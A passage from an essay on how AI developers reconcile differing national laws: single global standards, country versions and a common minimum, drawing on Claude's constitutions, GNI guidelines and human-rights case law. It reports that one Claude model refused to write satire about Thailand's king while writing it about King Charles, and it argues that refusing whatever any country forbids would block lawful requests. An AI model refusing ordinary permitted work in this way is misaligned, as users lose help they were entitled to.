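Many foreign companies have avoided adapting their own models to these rules. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it also cut off software developers there. Other companies use Chinese models in the products they sell in China. Samsung launched its Galaxy S24 phones in 2024 with Google's Gemini in most countries and Baidu's Ernie in China. Tesla introduced Grok in its American cars in 2025 and chose models from DeepSeek and ByteDance for its cars in China.

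Apple chose a similar arrangement. Its iPhones can pass questions to ChatGPT in many countries, but in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI for phones sold in China. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese regulator had still not approved the features. Phones with the same name and design can have different political limits depending on where they are sold. The foreign company doesn't have to write those limits, but it still chooses to sell a product that contains them.

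### Claude's two constitutions

Anthropic instead wrote one document for all its users. Its first constitution for Claude, published in May 2023, was a list of short principles. In training, Claude drafted an answer, criticized it under one of the principles and rewrote it. Later, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle from the list, and Anthropic trained Claude on those choices.

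The principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights show how a legal text can be used in training. One was to choose the answer that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Another was to choose the answer that most respected freedom of thought, expression and religion. The list also had principles meant to take account of people outside the West, including one to choose the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience.

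These principles could conflict over the flyer that mocks the king of Thailand. The principle on free expression favours writing it, and the one on non-Western audiences probably favours politely declining. Because training drew principles at random, Claude would have learned some mixture of the two without anyone deciding which should prevail. Training also used the Declaration's broad promises without the treaty tests and court decisions that lawyers use to apply them.

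The constitution of January 2026 replaces the list with a long explanation of how Anthropic wants Claude to think. Anthropic reasoned that a model that understands why it should behave a certain way will handle new situations better than one trained on separate rules. The text no longer draws on the Declaration, but it includes the rule of law and legitimate authority among the many things Claude should weigh, along with privacy, political freedom and individual wellbeing. Businesses that build on Claude may not use it for clearly illegal acts against their own users, such as unlawful discrimination or data collection.

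But Anthropic also wants Claude's conscience to act as a backstop where the law permits something terrible or gets worse. Claude would therefore need to judge for itself when a law had become that bad. The constitution doesn't list any countries whose laws deserve less respect.

Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. It wants Claude to take objections seriously, help people on their own terms, and be wary of making the world's cultures more alike. On divisive political questions, Claude should normally be even-handed and keep its opinions to itself, but it should state clear facts plainly even when some people won't like them. A Thai royalist and a republican could both welcome a fair explanation of section 112, Thailand's law against insulting the king, though they would still disagree about the flyer.

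The constitution contains no separate rules for Thailand or any other country, and Anthropic has handled the hardest jurisdictions, such as China and Russia, mainly by not offering Claude there. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are in unsupported countries such as China, citing legal and security risks. Using one document for every country doesn't guarantee uniform answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers about King Charles but refused to write them about the Thai king. That model came out four months before the new constitution, so its refusals aren't evidence of how well a model trained on the published text would follow it.

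## One global standard, local versions, or a common minimum?

Anthropic's constitution comes close to one global standard, X's geoblock gives some countries their own version of Grok, and OpenAI's red lines form a common minimum with local variation on top. To compare these designs, let F(j) be the set of outputs that jurisdiction j forbids, whether the prohibition binds the user or the company behind the model. The table shows whether each of three outputs belongs to F(j) in four jurisdictions.

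| Output | England | France | Thailand | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report that a neighbour, a private person, was fined for shoplifting in 2011 | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| A flyer mocking the king of Thailand | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A nude image made from a colleague's photo without her consent and kept private | Forbidden | Companies must take precautions against it | Not clearly forbidden | No federal ban |

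The English entry for the conviction is based on Britain's version of the GDPR, and Thailand's data protection act also restricts the use of criminal records. The French entry for the photo counts as a prohibition because of the duty on companies, although a user in France who keeps the image private might not be committing an offence.

The shared core, F(1) ∩ F(2) ∩ … ∩ F(n), is the set of outputs that every jurisdiction prohibits. England and France both prohibit reporting the conviction and making the image. Adding Thailand removes the prohibition on the image, and adding Ohio removes the one on reporting the conviction, which leaves the core empty. Adding a jurisdiction can never enlarge the core, because an output is excluded if even one jurisdiction permits it.

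To break no country's law, a model has to avoid every output in F(1) ∪ F(2) ∪ … ∪ F(n). This set grows as more countries are included. English and French law forbid two of the outputs and Thai law forbids the flyer, so the model would refuse all three requests even in Ohio, where none of these prohibitions applies. With every country included, it would also refuse most jokes about religion and much criticism of governments.

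Refusing all three requests would comply with all four laws, because none of them requires any of these outputs. But refusing can break the law where a country requires answers, as China does by limiting how often a model may refuse certain political questions. Suppose Ohio made AI companies report any public conviction that a user asked about. Because France forbids this, a model that answered the same way everywhere could not comply with both laws. Local versions could, by answering in Ohio and declining in France. But if a user in Ohio asked about a neighbour of their holiday home in Lyon, and both laws applied to the conversation, local versions could not comply with both either.

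As a compromise, a developer might have its model refuse whatever at least a share *t* of jurisdictions forbid. Setting *t* = 1 gives the shared core, and a very low *t* gives everything that any country forbids. Under the laws in the table, a model with *t* = 3/4 would conceal the shoplifting fine but could still make a fake nude image of the colleague. Worldwide, a threshold of four-fifths would include criminal defamation laws, which 160 countries have. The number of countries that prohibit an output is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

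### One standard for everyone

Under one global standard, a woman in Ohio gets the same protection from the image editor as a woman in London, and a Thai opponent of the monarchy gets the same help as a British one. A company that treats two people differently when they make the same request should give them a reason, and the fact that they live in different countries is often a bad one.

A single standard can also make it harder for governments to censor a model. If a company already has separate settings for each country, adding a restriction for one government is a small change. If it has no such settings, it must change the model for everyone or leave the country, and far more people would notice and object. This protection is weaker against a government with a large market, because the company may change the model worldwide rather than leave.

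A single standard is also easier to test. A company with 1,000 test requests has to check 1,000 answers under one standard but 190,000 under 190 local versions, before it tries other languages. A single standard makes faults easier for outsiders to spot, too. If a model writes flyers about one king but refuses to write them about another, a company with a single standard can't reply that it intended the difference.

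But somebody has to write the standard, and the models' current answers reflect a narrow range of tastes. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 leading models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. Asking more people for feedback didn't solve this by itself, because the answers they chose between were too alike. Prompting a model to write deliberately different answers for them to choose between worked better.

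OpenAI got a more encouraging result in 2025, when it asked over 1,000 people around the world how models should behave. Their views mostly matched its *Model Spec*, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. This is some evidence that one document can suit many people on ordinary requests. It is weaker evidence about the flyer, because people can agree on most of a long document and still disagree about the cases that matter most to them.

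A global standard can also restrict speech that no law forbids. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) cites earlier research in which vague rules often led to undue restrictions, although some models had become more open by April 2025.

Governments can respond to a global standard by banning the product, as Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did with Grok. Those governments had a good reason, but Thailand could do the same over a satirical flyer. Thais would then lose help with homework and contracts as well as satire, and might switch to a more restrictive model. A company should take that loss seriously, but it also needs to decide in advance what it won't give up, because otherwise each threatened ban will seem to justify another concession.

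### A version for each country

Local versions fit the democratic case for legal alignment best, because voters have some say in their own country's laws. A local version can also be more useful in small ways, such as describing the right country's unemployment benefits.

Local versions can also protect speech abroad, because a filter for users in Thailand doesn't affect a student in Boston. A supporter of free expression could therefore prefer a version openly made for Thailand to a global model that refuses all users who ask it to mock Thailand's king.

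Some people want countries to have their own models as well as their own settings. In a June 2026 opinion piece listed on NDTV's *Ai Restrictions* page, Shweta Rajpal Kohli argued that a country can't be sure of keeping access to a model it doesn't own, because a single order in one jurisdiction can switch it off. This is a good argument against depending on a single foreign supplier, but it doesn't settle how a national model should treat its users.

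National models can differ greatly in how much the public can find out about them. Two Swiss technical universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, with public weights and documented training data in more than a thousand languages. They wrote a charter based on Swiss political values, such as neutrality and consensus, to guide its answers on controversial questions. Anyone can read the charter, and people who dislike it can adapt the model. A user of a Chinese chatbot is much less likely to find out which answers the company has restricted.

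The main objection to local versions is that they would follow bad laws as well as good ones. In a country where sex between men is a crime, a fully compliant model might help the police identify gay men. That would suit the government, and perhaps most of the public, but it would harm the people who most needed protection from both.

Local versions also treat people unpredictably when they travel. If a student wrote the flyer in Boston and then flew to Bangkok, the same app would refuse to edit it, though the original might still be in the chat history. To apply the right rules, the company also has to know where its users are, and governments can demand the data it holds. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American case in which investigators sought to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had shared with an undercover officer. That request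 was narrow and helped solve a serious child safety case, but Thai police could use the same technique to find everyone who had asked for a flyer about the king. A company can reduce this risk by keeping fewer records.

### A few fixed rules

A common minimum lets people who disagree about satire share a model that never helps anyone commit torture. It is also attractive because the fixed rules and the local variation can each limit mistakes in the other. Local variation can correct a company that wrongly assumes its own sense of humour is universal, while the fixed rules give the company a public reason to refuse to comply if a government passes a monstrous law.

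Training a model to be both firm and flexible may be hard. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues tested how well models adapt to examples of a particular person's or group's judgments. Ordinary post-training made models better at following instructions but often worse at adapting to such examples, and a different training method recovered some of the lost flexibility. A developer that uses ordinary post-training to teach a model fixed rules should therefore check that the model can still adapt where variation is welcome. Kolt and colleagues note that it is not yet clear how widely companies will adopt methods that account for people's conflicting values.

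The larger difficulty is that somebody has to choose the fixed rules. Legal agreement is a poor way to choose them. As the table shows, no rule passes the strict count, and under the looser one the shoplifter is protected before the colleague. A developer needs to consider the harm directly. The harm the nude image does to the colleague, and how little the user loses when the model refuses, are better reasons for a worldwide refusal than the number of countries with a statute.

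The minimum should also include some things that the model will do everywhere, such as explaining a law and the main criticisms of it. If it contained only prohibitions, a local version could comply with all of them while refusing to discuss politics at all. Some governments won't accept these requirements, and the company may then have to leave those countries.

Courts, the UN and internet companies have developed several ways of limiting the discretion of whoever writes such rules.

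### How much latitude should each country have?

The European Court of Human Rights gives states some leeway, called the margin of appreciation. How much leeway a state gets depends partly on the level of agreement among member states, which lawyers call European consensus. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the court ruled that Northern Ireland could not punish sex between consenting men, partly because the great majority of member states no longer thought such punishment necessary.

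The court doesn't always follow the majority. When it decided *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), Ireland allowed abortion only to save the woman's life. The court found that a substantial majority of states allowed it on wider grounds, but still gave Ireland wide latitude because of the moral views of the Irish people. One of the three women who brought the case won, but only because Ireland gave her no workable way to find out whether she qualified for a legal abortion.

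The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that the margin fails the people who most need an international court, minorities who keep losing at home. George Letsas objects to consensus itself, because the point of a right is to protect people from what majorities prefer. Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou defends consensus because it gives judges something firmer than their own opinions and makes states more willing to accept their rulings. For an AI developer, relying on consensus would limit how far its staff could impose their own opinions, but a group that is unpopular in most countries would lose out worldwide.

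The margin also works differently for a model than for a banned book or a deleted post. A court reviews one decision, and the author can challenge the reasons officials gave for it, whereas a model answers millions of requests that no official has ruled on. The company would therefore have to grant latitude to written local rules that outsiders can examine, rather than let the model guess what a country would want. For example, it could allow wide latitude on nudity in art but little on criticism of rulers, where the UN Human Rights Committee rejects the margin altogether.

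### When local law conflicts with human rights

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) address companies directly but aren't binding. Under Principle 23, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour" human rights principles. According to the official commentary, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, they should do so as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate their efforts.

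This leaves a company to work out how to obey a law while honouring the right that the law violates. In 2017 and 2018, Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale interviewed company lawyers and others about such cases for *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards*. They distinguish laws that contradict human rights from laws that fall short of them. A company can do more than a weak law requires without breaking it, so a model can refuse to digitally undress the colleague in Ohio. Thailand's law against insulting the king, however, creates a real conflict. Companies facing such conflicts have complied in part, exempted one country from a global policy, gone to court, delayed complying, openly refused or left the country.

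For a social media company, such a conflict usually starts when an official orders it to remove a post. An AI company may have received no order, because the flyer doesn't exist yet. The company should first find out whether Thai law applies to it and whether anyone is likely to enforce that law. If it trains its model to refuse before any official asks, it may give the government more than officials would have demanded. The Oversight Board adds that a developer should help the companies building on its model understand when government pressure has affected its answers.

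The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded in 2008, has turned these principles into procedures. Under GNI's *Implementation Guidelines*, a company should ask the government to put its demand in writing, with the legal basis and the official's name. The company should interpret the demand and the government's jurisdiction narrowly, and challenge unlawful or excessive demands in suitable cases.

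A platform can comply narrowly with a country's law by hiding a single post from users there. A model's text doesn't exist until someone requests it, so a filter has to recognize a whole category, such as mockery of the king, and may also block a student's question about the law against it. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* advises governments against controlling what a model writes by restricting what goes into it, and warns that retraining makes mistakes hard to undo. By the same reasoning, a company should prefer a local filter to a change in the weights, and test the filter on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

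The Global Network Initiative (GNI)'s guidelines are less helpful when two rights conflict. Under the guidelines, a person should get the most protective rule when human rights treaties differ. But in the case of the neighbour's conviction, the rule that best protects the neighbour's privacy gives the least protection to the user's right to information. GNI concedes in *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* that it has no easy answers and that following its principles may lead a government to block the service.

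Independent assessors check whether member companies follow the principles, but the individual assessments are confidential. According to *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026), six companies completed assessments in 2025, including Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Telling users and the public

GNI also expects companies to tell users when a government has restricted something, giving the reason and the authority behind it. In 2024, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts at a government's request. Someone whose post was removed knows what is missing, but a chatbot's user never sees the flyer the model would otherwise have written and can't rely on the model's own account of why it refused.

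The notice therefore has to come from whatever part of the system applied the restriction. A filter can record that it used the Thai rule and display a fixed message. If training has spread the restriction through the weights, nothing in the system can reliably detect when it has affected an answer, which is another reason to keep local rules out of the weights. The company should also avoid storing the notice with the user's name, because those records would identify people who tried to mock the king.

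Companies can also disclose government demands to the public. Google published the first transparency report by a technology company in 2010, according to *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now report on demands too, but existing reports don't seem to cover government attempts to change a model's training data or safeguards. They also largely leave out content that officials flag under a company's own rules instead of the law.

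Counting government demands works better for posts than for AI models, because an order to remove a post affects one post, while a single request to adjust a safeguard could change millions of answers. A useful report would list which country made the request, what the company changed and where the change applies. It could also give the model's refusal rate on a fixed set of requests before and after the change. Secrecy orders will sometimes prevent companies from publishing these details.

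### Deciding one disputed norm

A developer could combine these tools into a procedure for any norm on which countries disagree:

1. Describe the output precisely enough for a court to rule on it.
2. Find out which laws forbid it, which require it, and whom they bind.
3. Decide whether the common minimum should cover it, given the harm it does, whether anyone can undo that harm, and what a refusal would cost.
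4. If the minimum doesn't cover it, ask whether the local rule is clear, has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Follow the rule if it passes. If it fails, comply only as far as necessary to protect people from a real threat.
5. Decide whose location counts.
6. Apply the local rule outside the shared weights, and tell users about it.
7. Publish the reasons, test the result and set a date to review it.

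One possible norm is that a model shouldn't reveal a private person's old, minor conviction, such as a named neighbour's 2011 fine for shoplifting. French law probably forbids the company to provide this information, Ohio law allows it, and neither requires it.

The output doesn't belong in the common minimum. The neighbour could lose a job or a friendship if the convictions became known, but people sometimes have good reasons to ask about them, and a model that refused worldwide would withhold information that Ohio's courts publish. The ICCPR doesn't clearly favour either country's balance between privacy and access to information. The French restriction is reasonably clear, protects a recognized right and leaves room for reporting on people in public life. It passes the fourth step, so the model should follow it in France and answer in Ohio.

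When a user in Ohio asks about someone in Lyon, it is better for the company to apply the law where the user is than to apply French law, though this leaves the person in Lyon less protected. *Google v CNIL* supports this choice because it required Google to remove links only from its versions for EU countries, and GNI also recommends a narrow view of jurisdiction. If the model can't tell where the user is, it should decline and ask, because the user can look for an answer elsewhere but a disclosure can't be undone.

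The company should put the rule in the search tool or in a filter for users in France. If the model mentions French privacy law only when it has found a conviction, users can infer that the person has one. The model should therefore give the same message about every private person, before it searches for a criminal record.

The company can test this with two invented people, one of whom has a shoplifting fine in a mock newspaper archive. Requests from Ohio should produce different answers about the two people, while requests from France should produce the same answer for both.
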